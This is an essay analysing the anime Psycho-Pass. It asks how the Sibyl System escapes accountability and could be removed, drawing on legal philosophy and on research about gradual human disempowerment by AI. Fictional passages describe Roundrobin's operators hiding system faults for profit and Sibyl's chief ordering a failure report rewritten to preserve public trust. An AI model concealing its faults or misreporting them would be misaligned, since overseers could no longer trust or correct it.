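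Sibyl would have had a weak case for exempting itself from judgment on the grounds that Kamui is one person and Sibyl is a committee. Kamui has a single body, but so in a way does Sibyl, which lives in one room and speaks with one voice. Kamui's surgery also resembles how Sibyl makes itself. Siddiqui reads the confrontation as a demand for someone to judge the judge, since Sibyl is exempt from the accountability it imposes on everyone else.

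### The night Sibyl read itself

The finale runs through a series of readings, most of which Psycho-Pass Wiki records.

| Who | Crime Coefficient | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Akane, as Kamui checks her on the way in | 31.3 to 36.5 | Nothing |
| Kasei's body, with Misako Togane inside | 325.7 | Kamui shoots and destroys her |
| Sibyl's brains | 307.4 | Sibyl destroys some of them |
| The remaining brains | 0 | Sibyl carries on |
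| Kamui | Over 400 | Sibyl tells Akane to kill him |

Kamui first shoots Kasei, who blocks the way, as soon as Sibyl lets the weapon read her. Akane then brings him to the room where the brains are. Sibyl acknowledges that he exists and authorises the collective Psycho-Pass. It is one of the first to be scanned under the new measure, and it fails. It removes the members responsible and says it will keep discarding whatever raises its score.

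The new kind of reading also applies to Kamui, and he fails by a wider margin. Sibyl wants Akane to execute him, but she means to arrest him. Then Sakuya Togane, an Enforcer and the son of the woman Kamui has just killed, arrives with a Dominator. Togane murdered Akane's grandmother, hoping to cloud Akane's mind, and now he taunts her with it. Her reading jumps from around 50 to 87.9, then drops again when Kamui calms her. Kamui and Togane shoot each other. Kamui dies immediately and Togane soon afterwards.

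Kamui, who has committed several massacres, does for Akane what she did for the hostage in the first episode. He also gets his answer, which Random Curiosity's *WHAT COLOR?* counts as a success because Sibyl now gives groups a single reading and "can technically scan itself".

How much of a success this is depends on which of the three demands one has in mind. For a few minutes, Sibyl accepts that its own rule applies to itself and faces the weapon it points at everyone else, but it doesn't accept the same consequence. A citizen with a reading of 307 is killed, with no time to work out which part of himself is to blame and discard it. Shimazu got that kind of time only because Akane broke protocol.

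There was no outside judge either. Kamui held the gun, but Sibyl provided both the number and the permission to fire. Sibyl also agreed to the trial, supplied the evidence, picked the guilty members and announced that the rest were clean. Siddiqui points out that the public, which Sibyl supposedly serves, still had no part in it.

A purge also doesn't remove responsibility for past acts. A bank that sacks the traders who cheated its customers still owes those customers their money. Sibyl as a whole ordered Kagari's death, so the members who remain after a purge are still responsible for it. Sibyl wouldn't see this problem, because the Crime Coefficient measures only what somebody might do next.

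### Which members did it remove?

Fans noticed that the purge fits badly with the first season, in which every member is criminally asymptomatic. Anime News Network's review of *Psycho-Pass 2* complains that brains with readings over 300 should therefore not exist. The reviewer doubts that they could have clouded over in the isolation of the tank, and concludes that their readings must already have been that high when Sibyl took them in.

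If that is right, the purge did more harm than good. The scanner works on people with high readings, so Sibyl removed the members it could read and kept the rest. A group made up entirely of people like Makishima would also score 0. Alternatively, a collective reading may measure something about the network that doesn't show up in any single brain, but then it is unclear why destroying particular brains would help. The story doesn't settle this, and the change of writer between seasons may be the real explanation.

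### What an average hides

Nor does the story say how Sibyl combines many minds into one number. The simplest method would be to take the mean. Suppose that Sibyl has 247 members, of whom 40 read 400 and 207 read 50. (The readings are invented.) The mean is

(40 × 400 + 207 × 50) ÷ 247 ≈ 107

That makes the group a latent criminal. If Sibyl removes the 40, the mean falls to 50 and the group passes, but it has easier ways to pass.

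| What Sibyl does | Members | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 247 | 107 |
| Removes all 40 members who read 400 | 207 | 50 |
| Removes only 6 of them | 241 | 99.4 |
| Removes nobody and recruits 17 people who read 0 | 264 | 99.8 |

Removing six members would bring Sibyl's average below 100, though 34 members with lethal readings would remain. In the last row, recruiting 17 more people like Makishima also brings it below 100, because asymptomatic killers have low scores and each one lowers the average.

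The same calculation looks much worse when applied to ordinary people, such as 247 tenants of an apartment block. Individual scans would clear 207 of them, but a collective scan would class all 247 as latent criminals. The 207 couldn't change that result through therapy, because their own readings would already be fine.

Averaging can also protect a dangerous person. If a man who scores 400 is in a group with ten people who score 50, the group's mean is about 82, so the trigger would lock. Sibyl could use the group's highest score instead, but then one person's high score would condemn everyone in the group.

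No formula for combining scores will fix this, because the tenants don't act together. Sibyl's members do, which is a good reason to give Sibyl a group reading. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit explain how a group can reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. Suppose three members of Sibyl must decide whether to kill a man, and have agreed to do so only if he is dangerous and a stun wouldn't stop him.

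| | Is he dangerous? | Would a stun fail? | Kill him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote on the two questions and follow the rule, the man dies, although only one of them thinks he should. Scanning the three separately wouldn't reveal this danger, because it comes from how they vote. So Kamui was right that Sibyl needs to be judged as a whole. But a useful check would cover its procedures and its record of decisions, and a Dominator scans only minds.

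Aparisi-França asks whether members of a government are complicit in horrors that they didn't vote for and couldn't prevent. Unlike a tenant who lives down the hall from a murderer, Member B holds a position that he could have resigned from in protest if he had a body.

### Scoring a whole community

In *Providence*, the scientist Milicia Stronskaya has worked out the basis of the Conflict Coefficient, which would let Sibyl manage wars and foreign relations by scoring whole communities. In Siddiqui's reading, it uses the same method of prediction that Sibyl applies to individuals in Japan.

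Forecasting conflict isn't sinister in itself. VIEWS, a research project run from Uppsala and Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict, by country and for squares of land about 55 kilometres across. An aid agency could use them to decide where to store food, and a wrong forecast would mean storing some of it in the wrong place.

The trouble starts when somebody uses a place's score against the people who live there. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 forbids punishing civilians in enemy hands for offences they didn't personally commit, and bans collective penalties. A drone that fired on a district because its Conflict Coefficient had passed some threshold would do what the convention was meant to stop, since most people in any district are like the 207 tenants.

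Sibyl sometimes overlooks a group's record of violence if the group is useful. The Peacebreakers, a secret government unit that has gone rogue, kill Stronskaya for her papers. By the end of the film, Sibyl has agreed to give them the papers and an island state in return for help with its expansion abroad. The deal helps drive Akane to her public protest in the film's last minutes.

### Keeping to the rules it announced

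In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller tells the story of a king called Rex who tries to make laws for his subjects and fails in eight ways. In the last, Rex has written a good code, but his judgments have nothing to do with it. Fuller thought that officials who ignore their own published rules have failed to make law at all, because people can't guide their lives by rules that nobody applies. He saw law as a kind of bargain in which citizens follow the rules and the government promises to judge them only by those rules.

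Sibyl usually keeps that bargain, at least over the thresholds of 100 and 300, so citizens can plan around them. But Kagari kept his side, and Kasei still shot him. He had just beaten the raiders' guards in the basement of Nona Tower, where he was trying to stop an attack on Sibyl. According to Holthaus, Sibyl later tells Akane that it compared what he would contribute to society in his lifetime with the risk that he would reveal its secret. Citizens have never heard of that calculation, and a clear Hue would not have protected Kagari from it.

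*First Inspector* centers on the same fault, since Sibyl has to set aside its own rules to order Azusawa's death. It relents only when Shindo refuses and insists that Azusawa has a right to atone.

English kings used to claim a similar power. James II exempted Catholic officers from a law that barred them from the army, and in 1686 the judges in *Godden v Hales* ruled that he could. He lost his throne in 1688, and the Bill of Rights of 1689 declared that the Crown could not suspend laws without Parliament's consent. It also condemned the way James had exempted people from them.

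James at least set rules aside to spare people. Most legal systems still let somebody show mercy by pardoning a convict or dropping a charge, and Akane was seeking mercy when she bargained for a Dominator that only stuns. Setting a rule aside to kill someone is much harder to defend, because the victim had relied on the rule for protection.

Shindo's refusal helps, but he could only refuse to pull the trigger himself, and Sibyl could have sent someone else. Azusawa would have had a right to the published threshold only if some court could have held Sibyl to it.

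A. V. Dicey, a Victorian constitutional lawyer, made that point central to his account of the rule of law. In 1885 he wrote that every official, "from the Prime Minister down to a constable or a collector of taxes", is as responsible as any other citizen for what he does without legal justification. Dicey wanted ordinary courts to enforce this, as they had in cases like that of John Entick, a writer whose house the king's messengers ransacked in 1762 on a minister's orders. Entick sued them for trespass, and the court awarded him damages because no law had authorised the search.

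Sibyl's Japan has nobody to whom Kagari's family could complain, and the film *Providence* opens with a plan to abolish the Ministry of Justice.

### Who judges the judge

An old legal maxim, which courts apply strictly, is that nobody should be a judge in their own cause. In 1852 the House of Lords threw out a ruling by Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, in favour of a canal company in which he owned shares. None of the judges thought the shares had influenced him, but they ruled as they did because the public had no way to be sure.

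Misako Togane would fail this rule. Her foundation held the patents on the surgery that made Kamui. As Kasei, she directs the police who are hunting him, and she has his surgeon killed because the surgeon knows who she is.

Thomas Hobbes accepted the maxim for disputes between ordinary people, but he thought it couldn't apply to the sovereign. In *Leviathan*, he argues that a sovereign who can repeal any law can release himself from it whenever he likes, so a promise to obey his own laws has no force: "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound." He also argues that a judge who could punish the sovereign would be the real sovereign and would need a judge in turn, "and so continually without end".

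*Psycho-Pass* provides some evidence for Hobbes. In Sibyl's early days, an outside team used an AI called Roundrobin to find the system's faults. The team learned that it gained more by keeping a fault secret than by reporting it, and it became Bifrost, the society that bets on disasters and then arranges them. Nobody was checking the team, and it ended up as bad as anything it checked. At the end of *First Inspector*, Sibyl absorbs Bifrost's system.

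In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argues that people set up governments because they are bad at judging their own cases. An absolute ruler is only a man, so he is bad at it too, and he has an army. Locke compared accepting such a ruler for the sake of safety to taking care to avoid polecats and foxes but being content to be "devoured by lions".

He also suggested that in a well-ordered state, legislators meet for a while, make the laws, and then go home to live under them. Legislators who will be paying a tax next year have a reason to keep it fair. This does much to answer Hobbes's worry that a ruler bound only by himself is not bound, because the people who make the laws spend the rest of the year subject to them.

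Sibyl's members are brains kept in tanks, and they can't return to ordinary life. They don't walk past street scanners, need careers or worry that a bad week will cost them their freedom. Even if they sincerely promised to live by their own rules, they would find the promise hard to keep, because most of the rules are about things they never do.

The infinite chain of judges that Hobbes feared doesn't arise if the judges can check each other. Voters can remove a legislature, courts can strike down its laws, and in many countries the legislature can remove a corrupt judge. Even a court with nothing above it can correct itself. In 1998, the House of Lords ruled that Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, had no immunity from arrest. It then emerged that one of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, chaired a charity that belonged to Amnesty International, which had taken part in the case against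 Pinochet. The Lords set aside their decision, and a new panel reheard the case and reached much the same result on narrower grounds.

Sibyl could copy this to some extent. Members with no connection to Togane could have judged her instead of leaving her to run the hunt. But all the members have a stake in Sibyl's survival, so a new panel would have the same conflict of interest on any question that affects it.

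### The best case for an exemption

Legal systems exempt judges from some rules that apply to everyone else. In 1971, an Indiana judge named Harold Stump approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing, and the girl was told she was having her appendix out. She learned the truth as an adult and sued. The United States Supreme Court held in 1978 that she couldn't sue the judge, because approving petitions was part of his job.

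The argument for this rule is better than that outcome suggests. Half the people who come before a judge lose, and many of them are angry and some can afford to sue. A judge who had to defend a lawsuit after every hard decision would start to decide in favour of whoever was most likely to sue. The immunity protects future defendants who need a judge willing to rule against such people.

A defender of Sibyl could strengthen this argument by pointing out that hunting murderers clouds the mind in the story, as it did with Kogami and Ginoza. If Sibyl's members had to keep their readings under 100 by ordinary means, the job would disqualify anyone who did it properly, and Japan would lose its judges as fast as it loses its Inspectors. Only people whose readings never rise could do this work for fifty years, so the exemption comes with the job, like a surgeon's permission to cut people open.

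This is a real reason to ignore the stress that judging causes, but it doesn't justify all that Sibyl needs, because a judge's immunity covers only what she does as a judge. In the 2000s, two judges in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, took more than $2 million from people connected with private youth prisons. One of the judges, Mark Ciavarella, sent children there for offences as small as mocking a school official online. A federal court held that the families couldn't sue him for what he did on the bench, but they could sue over the scheme behind it, and in 2022 a judge awarded the victims about $200 million. Ciavarella had already been sentenced to 28 years in prison for his part in the scheme.

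The families could also have his judgments overturned, and Pennsylvania's Supreme Court threw out thousands of convictions. American courts defend judicial immunity partly by arguing that a wronged party can appeal instead of suing. Sibyl's members are also immune, but the people they judge have no way to appeal.

In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for their official acts, which the dissenting justices thought would put the president above the law. Even that ruling left private crimes open to prosecution. Toma killed his victims for his own reasons before he joined Sibyl, so neither a judge's immunity nor a president's would cover him.

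## How could such a system be changed or removed?

Nobody in Sibyl's Japan can put Toma on trial, so ending his power would require changing the whole system or bringing it down. At the end of the first season, Akane tells Sibyl that somebody will come to its room one day and switch it off. Switching it off might be easy, since the brains are all under one building. But Dominators don't work without a connection to Sibyl, so the police would have no usable weapons, and employers would lose the scores they use for hiring.

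### A country that lives on one crop

Whoever took over would also inherit Sibyl's food supply. According to Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Hyperoats*, a scientist named Nobuaki Kudama developed the genetically modified grain in the 2060s, after migration to the cities left too few people to work the land. Hyper-oats now make up 99% of the country's food, and Sibyl can keep the borders closed because Japan no longer has to import food. Angry Anime Bitches' *Psycho-Pass Episode 19* (2013) adds that no agricultural workers are left.

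Because the oat plants are almost identical, a disease that kills one could kill them all. Only Kudama's protective virus, Uka-no-Mitama, prevents this. In 1970, a fungus destroyed about 15% of the United States maize crop because most of the plants shared one inherited weakness. Farmers recovered quickly by going back to older kinds of seed. Sibyl's Japan seems to have no other crop in reserve, no farmers to plant one and no trading partners to fill the gap. If the oats failed completely, the rest of the food supply would feed about one person in a hundred.

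Hunger would threaten Sibyl in a way it doesn't threaten other governments, because hungry people are frightened and angry, and Crime Coefficients would rise everywhere. In a country of 12 million, a shortage that pushed one person in fifty above 100 would give the police 240,000 new latent criminals to stun and lock up.

Citizens have also lost the habit of judging danger for themselves, as the crowd showed when it watched a man in a helmet beat a woman to death. Sibyl has run for more than fifty years, and hardly anyone in Japan remembers life without it. Outside fiction, skills can fade much faster. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it a few months later, they found precancerous growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before they started using AI. The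 patients were different in the two periods, so the AI may not explain the whole drop.

### Sabotage, revenge and profit

The characters who turn against Sibyl, or try to use it, want very different things.

| Strategy | Aim | Cost | Effect on Sibyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makishima attacks the food supply | Make people live by their own will | Famine, if it had worked | None, because he fails |
| Kogami kills Makishima | Stop a murderer whom the law can't judge | Another killing, and exile | It loses a recruit |
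| Bifrost bets on Sibyl's blind spots | Profit | The lives its schemes destroy | It absorbs Bifrost's system |
| Akane works from within | Keep the law alive until people can do without Sibyl | Her silence, and later her freedom | It makes concessions |

Makishima thinks people are no longer fully human because they let Sibyl choose for them. According to Siddiqui, he wants to see the "splendour of people's souls", which he believes only free will can bring out. Kogami discovers his plan with the help of Saiga, the former professor, who asks an anonymous message board of dissidents how they would bring down the government. The Fandom Post (2013) finds it hard to believe that Kogami could guess Makishima's next move so well, but thinks the risk of relying on one crop is real. Makishima murders Kudama for what he knows and, according to Psycho-Pass Wiki, takes the dead man's fingers and eyeballs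 to get past biometric checks.

A famine would force people to make their own decisions, but mostly about finding food. They might also accept any ruler who could feed them, including Sibyl. Even people who share Makishima's opinion of Sibyl have a moral reason to object to his plan. He would be deciding how millions of people should live, and whether they should live at all, without asking them, which is what he criticizes Sibyl for doing.

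Kogami's aim is narrower. He concludes that the law can't judge Makishima or protect anyone from him, so he does both himself. John Locke thought people were poor judges in their own cases, but he still held that anyone may punish a wrongdoer where there is no common judge. This defence fits Kogami better than it fits most vigilantes, because Sibyl can't score Makishima and wants to recruit him, so nobody in Japan was going to convict him.

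Akane's bargain with Sibyl supports Kogami's case for killing Makishima. If she had brought Makishima in alive, he would probably have ended up back in Nona Tower, with another chance to become one of the country's rulers, but Kogami shot him first.

Kogami kills Makishima to avenge a colleague, and Locke distrusted private punishment because of motives like this. Kogami's solution also depends on his being there with a gun. He flees the country, Sibyl carries on as before, and the law will be no better able to deal with the next person like Makishima.

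Bifrost understands Sibyl's weaknesses better than either man, thanks to Roundrobin, the old AI that was supposed to find and report them. Bifrost's leaders, the Congressmen, send orders through agents to ordinary people. Siddiqui notes that these people are often vulnerable immigrants who each do a small job without knowing its purpose. They mean no harm, so their Hues stay clear and the scanners do not flag them. When Sibyl improved and Roundrobin found fewer faults, the Congressmen began to create problems of their own to bet on.

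Bifrost has no wish to remove Sibyl, because that would end its game. It makes money only while a fault stays secret, whereas a short seller, who bets that a company's share price will fall, can make money by revealing that the company is lying about its accounts. Governments can also reward disclosure. In the United States, a whistleblower whose information leads to a large penalty for securities fraud can receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The people who ran Roundrobin might have stayed honest if someone outside Sibyl had paid them for every fault they published.

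### People protect the law

In the last episode of the first season, Kogami asks Akane why she defends a law that can't judge the wicked or protect the innocent. She answers that people protect the law, rather than the law protecting people. In the speech, which Siddiqui quotes at length, she describes law as "neither the provisions nor the system" but the accumulated feelings of everyone who has hated evil and looked for a right way to live. She says anger and hatred can easily destroy it, so people have to keep defending it.

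Akane Tsunemori is separating the law from Sibyl's orders. Sibyl decides who may be shot, but it can't make a killing just, and someone who cares about justice can obey Sibyl for now and still think it is wrong. The American judge Learned Hand made a similar point about liberty in a 1944 speech, saying that it lies in people's hearts and that "when it dies there, no constitution, no law, no court can save it."

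Akane Tsunemori believes people protect the law by choosing not to act on hatred. She tries to stop Kogami because, on this view, every act of revenge weakens the law, even when the victim deserves to die. The same belief keeps her from attacking Sibyl. Destroying the machine wouldn't create a public that cared about justice, and she had seen in the riots what a frightened public could do.

Feelings are an unreliable basis for law, however. Citizens who killed each other during the riots often thought they were defending themselves against evil. Siddiqui also points out that Sibyl's law, ironically, already depends on people's feelings, since the scanners measure little else. Sibyl lacks a way for people to argue about their feelings, hear the other side and reach a decision they can later correct. Courts and parliaments exist for this purpose, and they consist largely of the provisions that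 Akane plays down in her speech but is prepared to go to prison for by the time of *Providence*.

### Why Akane shoots Chief Kasei

In *Providence*, set in 2118, Akane opposes the plan to dissolve the Ministry of Justice. Sibyl makes a deal with the Peacebreakers and closes the case, but Akane raids their island anyway. Sibyl then promotes her to a senior post in the welfare ministry. Akane writes to Kogami that she means to challenge Sibyl's control of justice, and she shoots Chief Kasei at the ceremony for her appointment. Her Crime Coefficient stays low throughout.

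In *Psycho-Pass: Providence*, Akane Tsunemori, a senior official, shoots the head of the Public Safety Bureau in front of an audience, and the scanners still rate Tsunemori as harmless. If the Crime Coefficient were the only law, she would have done nothing wrong and would have to go free. Treating the shooting as a crime requires a law that applies whatever her reading is, and people to apply it. By taking her into custody, the police concede that such a law is needed, and Sibyl's plans to expand are put on hold.

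The street murder had already shown that a killer can have a clean reading, but the police could blame the helmets for that. They can't explain Akane's clean reading the same way. She also acts openly and stays to face the consequences, whereas Kogami ran. In his "Letter from Birmingham Jail" (1963), Martin Luther King wrote that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do it "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty."

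Her act fits the first and last of those conditions better than the second. King's movement was non-violent, and many philosophers include non-violence in the definition of civil disobedience. Akane could answer that she destroyed a machine Sibyl uses as its public face, not a person. But a living member of the network may have been inside Kasei's body, as Toma was in the first season. The audience also believes it has seen a woman die, and Akane doesn't correct this belief, so her defence of the law relies on the same lie that keeps Sibyl in power.

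Siddiqui gives a reason to think that only an act like this could have worked. Ordinary legal systems can change when people break the law, because an arrest leads to a trial and a public argument, but algorithmic systems are more rigid and give people less room to disobey. When Rosa Parks refused to give up her bus seat in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955, her arrest set off a boycott, and the following year a federal court struck down segregation on the city's buses. If an automatic barrier had kept Black passengers away from the front seats, there would have been no arrest that day and no boycott. Akane finds a rule that Sibyl can't enforce automatically and breaks it in public.

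Akane Tsunemori is detained for about two years for challenging the system. She hasn't given up, and Eisenbeis notes in *Psycho-Pass 3 Episode 7* that viewers glimpse her plan near the end of the third season. She is released at the end of *First Inspector*.

### Does she restrain Sibyl or help it last?

When Akane tells Sibyl that people will one day switch it off, it tells her to resist and suffer, because her struggle will help it evolve. This is close to what Siddiqui calls recuperation, in which powerful institutions survive by absorbing ideas that threaten them. In Siddiqui's account, Akane often persuades Sibyl by appealing to its belief that it is the ideal system and showing it what it is missing.

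Sibyl has a long record of absorbing challenges. It offers Makishima a seat, turns Kamui's challenge into a new kind of scan, takes over Bifrost's system, and grants Akane an election in which its own candidate soon leads. A critic could say that Akane has become Sibyl's best adviser, because she finds the flaws that would otherwise cause a revolt and Sibyl fixes just enough to stay in power.

The critic is partly right, but concessions sometimes outlast the purpose they were made for. In 1878 Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, had socialist organisations banned. In the 1880s he introduced sickness, accident and old-age insurance, partly to win workers away from socialism. The socialists still won more votes than any other party in 1890, but the insurance outlasted both Bismarck and the empire.

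A useful way to judge Akane's victories is by whether each one lets someone outside Sibyl refuse Sibyl next time. Sibyl's agreement to spare Kogami doesn't, because Sibyl could change its mind the next day. The collective Psycho-Pass doesn't either, since Sibyl controls the scan. An election might, if another one follows. A surviving Ministry of Justice could do the most, because it would employ people whose job was to apply a standard other than Sibyl's.

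By that measure, Akane mostly helped Sibyl survive before 2118, and the shooting that year was her first serious attempt to limit it. Even then she kept its secret, which has probably helped it more than anything else anyone has done.

### When a state stops needing its people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of real governments without any plot or coup. Governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because they need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than voting, and that we underrate it because we have never seen a state without it. The nearest examples are states that live on oil money, which depend less on taxing their people and are freer to ignore them.

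If AI did most of the work, tax revenue would come mainly from AI profits. Automated weapons wouldn't refuse to fire on a crowd, as police and soldiers can, and a state with enough surveillance could break up a protest before it started. Software might also write laws too complicated for people to use without software. Crime and petty corruption could fall at the same time, so life might seem to be getting better.

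Sibyl has only partly freed itself from depending on people. It doesn't need farmers, so a farmers' strike couldn't put pressure on it. But it still needs people to pull the trigger, which is why Shindo could refuse to kill Azusawa. It also needs most citizens to stay calm, since it couldn't arrest them all. That gives it a reason to treat them decently, but perhaps not a very reliable one, because drugs can also keep Psycho-Pass readings low, as they do at the nuclear-waste centre.

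Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, taxing AI revenue and making democratic processes faster and more representative. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries that ignore them will gain an advantage. Payments to people who lose their jobs could backfire, since the state would then have power over citizens instead of depending on their taxes. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

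Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account treats people as onlookers. He argues that its feedback loops only make things worse, whereas people also interpret what is happening to them, organise and push back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on AI. Jedlička imagines two camps forming, one of people whose livelihoods depend on AI and one of people who have lost theirs. He also expects outcomes to differ between countries because their institutions differ, so he doubts that the loss of control would be global. The expectation of powerful AI might cause an upheaval before the technology arrives.

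Other critics doubt that everyone would gradually lose power. They say that if AI systems did what their owners wanted, the owners would end up with the power. The brains that make up Sibyl are already in that position.

Jedlička is convincing about the early stages. The screenwriters had some power because the studios needed scripts. But he admits that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and a strike works only while somebody needs the strikers. His examples are good reasons to expect resistance, but they don't show that it would succeed after people had lost their bargaining power, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues. He also accepts that early choices can become very hard to reverse, as when a British law of 1846 settled the width of railway tracks. Together, the two papers suggest that people should decide what to keep in human hands while they can still refuse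 to cooperate.

### What removal would take

Sibyl's citizens would first have to learn that a network of human brains rules them. They can't make an informed decision about removing it while they believe it is a machine. Even if they learned the truth tomorrow, shutting Sibyl down would leave them with no courts and no working police.

Anyone who removed Sibyl would need something to put in its place. Germany's constitution allows parliament to dismiss a chancellor only by electing a successor at the same time. The rule is a response to the Weimar Republic, where parties that agreed on little else could join forces to bring down a government. Parliament has removed only one chancellor this way, Helmut Schmidt in 1982. Removing an institution without a replacement can be dangerous. In May 2003 the American-led occupation of Iraq dissolved the army, leaving hundreds of thousands of trained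 men without work, and some of them joined the insurgency.

Replacing Sibyl would require people who can do its work, and training them would take years. Japan would have to teach farmers to grow other crops, reopen universities and find judges. Detectives would be the hardest to train, because learning to profile criminals can raise their own Crime Coefficients. Sibyl would therefore have to stop locking up people with high readings before Japan could train the police needed to replace it.

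The fear caused by a change of government would raise everyone else's readings too. The scanners would show a rise in criminality even if the transition were peaceful, and Sibyl could cite this as proof that the country wasn't ready. Any agreement to replace Sibyl would need to suspend the thresholds of 100 and 300 at the start, or at least stop the killing.

Finally, people need a lawful way to dismiss their rulers. This can come from inside a dictatorship. In November 1976, a year after Francisco Franco died, the parliament he had created in Spain voted 425 to 59 for a law that replaced it with an elected one. Voters approved the law in a referendum the next month. Many members who voted for it were ending their own careers, but they could expect to go home and live under the new government.

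Sibyl's members have nowhere else to live, so they may fear that dismissal means death. Pulling the plug, as Akane imagines someone doing, would kill a few hundred people, some of whom may have harmed nobody before Sibyl took them. A new government could instead cut the network off from the scanners and Dominators, keep the brains alive and let a court decide what to do about Toma. That offer would also give the members a reason to step down peacefully.

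Akane's silence made sense when it was impossible to prepare for life without Sibyl. But the secret protects Sibyl whether or not anyone is training judges or planting other crops. If nobody is, her silence doesn't bring the shutdown she promised any closer.

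## How far can the story count as evidence about rule by machines?

Akane keeps Sibyl's secret partly because the riots have convinced her that the country would collapse without the system. For her the riots are evidence, but Gen Urobuchi, the lead writer, invented them. He could just as easily have written a city where the police admitted that the scanners had a fault and most people stayed calm.

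### What the makers were trying to do

Urobuchi took from Philip K. Dick both the idea of arresting people before they commit a crime and the idea of putting human minds behind the police machinery. As *Mindless happiness* recounts, the forecasts in Dick's 1956 story "The Minority Report" come from three clairvoyant mutants. Dick's police chief shows the mutants to a new colleague on his first day, whereas Chief Kasei kills people who find Sibyl's brains.

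In an interview that Nakamura translates, Urobuchi says that the series is about a world "where people are saved by the control and become happy". He did not set out to attack such a society, but he adds that it produces distortions, which his detectives deal with. Katsuyuki Motohiro, the executive director, described the setting as a cross between Google and Disneyland.

Urobuchi therefore needed Sibyl to make most people happy but still leave enough crime to keep the police busy. A crime series also needs a murderer who is hard to catch, and Makishima fits because the scanners can't read him. His immunity is good plotting, but it gives us no reason to expect people like him under real scoring systems.

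On an online programme in December 2019, the scriptwriter Makoto Fukami and the AI researcher Kō Ishiyama discussed how much of Sibyl is feasible. According to Morrissy, Ishiyama said that counter-terrorism agencies already analyse the movements of people who might become terrorists. He thought the difficulty was deciding what to do with such estimates. He asked whether a good person is simply someone who commits no crimes, and how to treat thoughts that nobody acts on.

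Fukami was more doubtful about the hardware. He mentioned a theory that the brain works like a radio receiver tuned to the rest of the body, so consciousness isn't in the brain alone. If that were true, the bodiless brains in Nona Tower might lack something a judge needs.

Ishiyama's opinion is some evidence that people could build parts of Sibyl, but not that scoring everybody would bring peace. Morrissy doesn't report either man discussing whether it would.

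### What scholars have found in it

Several scholars have tried to explain why people under Sibyl behave so well when they rarely see a police officer. Santy and Soelistyo, in *The Panoptic Sibyl System and the Dystopia in Gen Urobuchi's Psycho Pass*, compare Sibyl with the Panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century. A guard in a central tower could look into any cell, but the prisoners could never tell whether he was watching. The French philosopher Michel Foucault used the design to illustrate how modern institutions get people to police themselves. Santy and Soelistyo find six similarities. One is that people can see the street scanners but don't know when they will be checked.

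The comparison with Bentham's panopticon explains why Akane's friends worry about their Hues even when nobody is accusing them of anything. But Bentham's prisoner can stay out of trouble by behaving well, whatever he feels, while Sibyl's citizens can't, because the scanners read their feelings. Chika Shimazu, the hostage in the first episode, was nearly killed even though she had done nothing wrong.

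In his Mediamatic essay, Parvez Alam adds another difference, which is that a guard in a tower may be biased, whereas Sibyl's authority depends on people thinking it is not. Alam thinks pattern recognition describes Sibyl better. Sibyl looks for unusual readings, much as a bank looks for a card used in two countries within an hour. He suggests the writers may have noticed the problem too, since they gave the name Panopticon to an older AI that Sibyl made redundant.

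Nakamura uses Foucault's later idea of "security", in which modern governments control a population largely by looking after it. Each morning a pink holographic jellyfish named Candy tells Akane the colour of her Hue, how many calories she ate the day before and how stressed the city is likely to be. This sounds like care, but it also keeps her calm and productive. Nakamura's reading captures the cheerful side of life under Sibyl, which the prison comparison misses.

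Nakamura also treats the series as a thought experiment that refutes Ken Booth, a theorist of international relations who holds that real security comes from freeing people. But Booth defines security as the absence of threats, and he counts a state that endangers its own citizens as a threat. By that definition, Kagari, whom the state locked up at five, was never secure. The series does illustrate that people can feel safe without being free, but that is consistent with Booth's view.

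The criminologist Mark Wood (2019) calls Sibyl's rule "algorithmic tyranny", meaning a society in which algorithms do nearly all the classifying and crime becomes a category of data. As Siddiqui explains, Wood builds on John Cheney-Lippold's idea of a "measurable type". For example, an advertising company may class a woman as a man because her browsing resembles men's, and then show her adverts for men. The label "latent criminal" works in a similar way, but people given it can also lose their jobs and their freedom. Wood's approach helps explain Okura, who kidnapped Shimazu after a scan convinced him he had no future.

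However, Wood's phrase doesn't fit the people behind the scanners. Santy and Soelistyo cite the episode in which Kozaburo Toma, the murderer who joined Sibyl, says that ruling the world gives him infinite pleasure, which makes him a very old kind of tyrant.

Siddiqui's own reading is about law. In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that the law is a prediction of what courts will do. Siddiqui follows William MacNeil, who found a more extreme version of this idea in the film *Minority Report*, where the state predicts the facts and bypasses the courts. This helps to explain why Sibyl's Japan has no trials.

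But Sibyl reverses Holmes's idea. Holmes imagined a bad man who asks his lawyer what the courts will do to him, so that he can stay out of trouble. Under Sibyl, the state makes predictions about the man instead. He knows what will happen to him if he scores 100 or 300, but not what he will score tomorrow.

Hourigan (2018), in *The symptoms of the just*, also starts from the absence of courts. He argues that Sibyl applies its rules without any basis in social recognition, so public recognition of what it is doing always threatens it. Nakamura describes a scene in the thirteenth episode that fits this argument. When Ginoza reports that a Dominator has failed, Chief Kasei gets him to rewrite the report, telling him that perfect functioning matters less than whether "people continue to trust that it is perfect".

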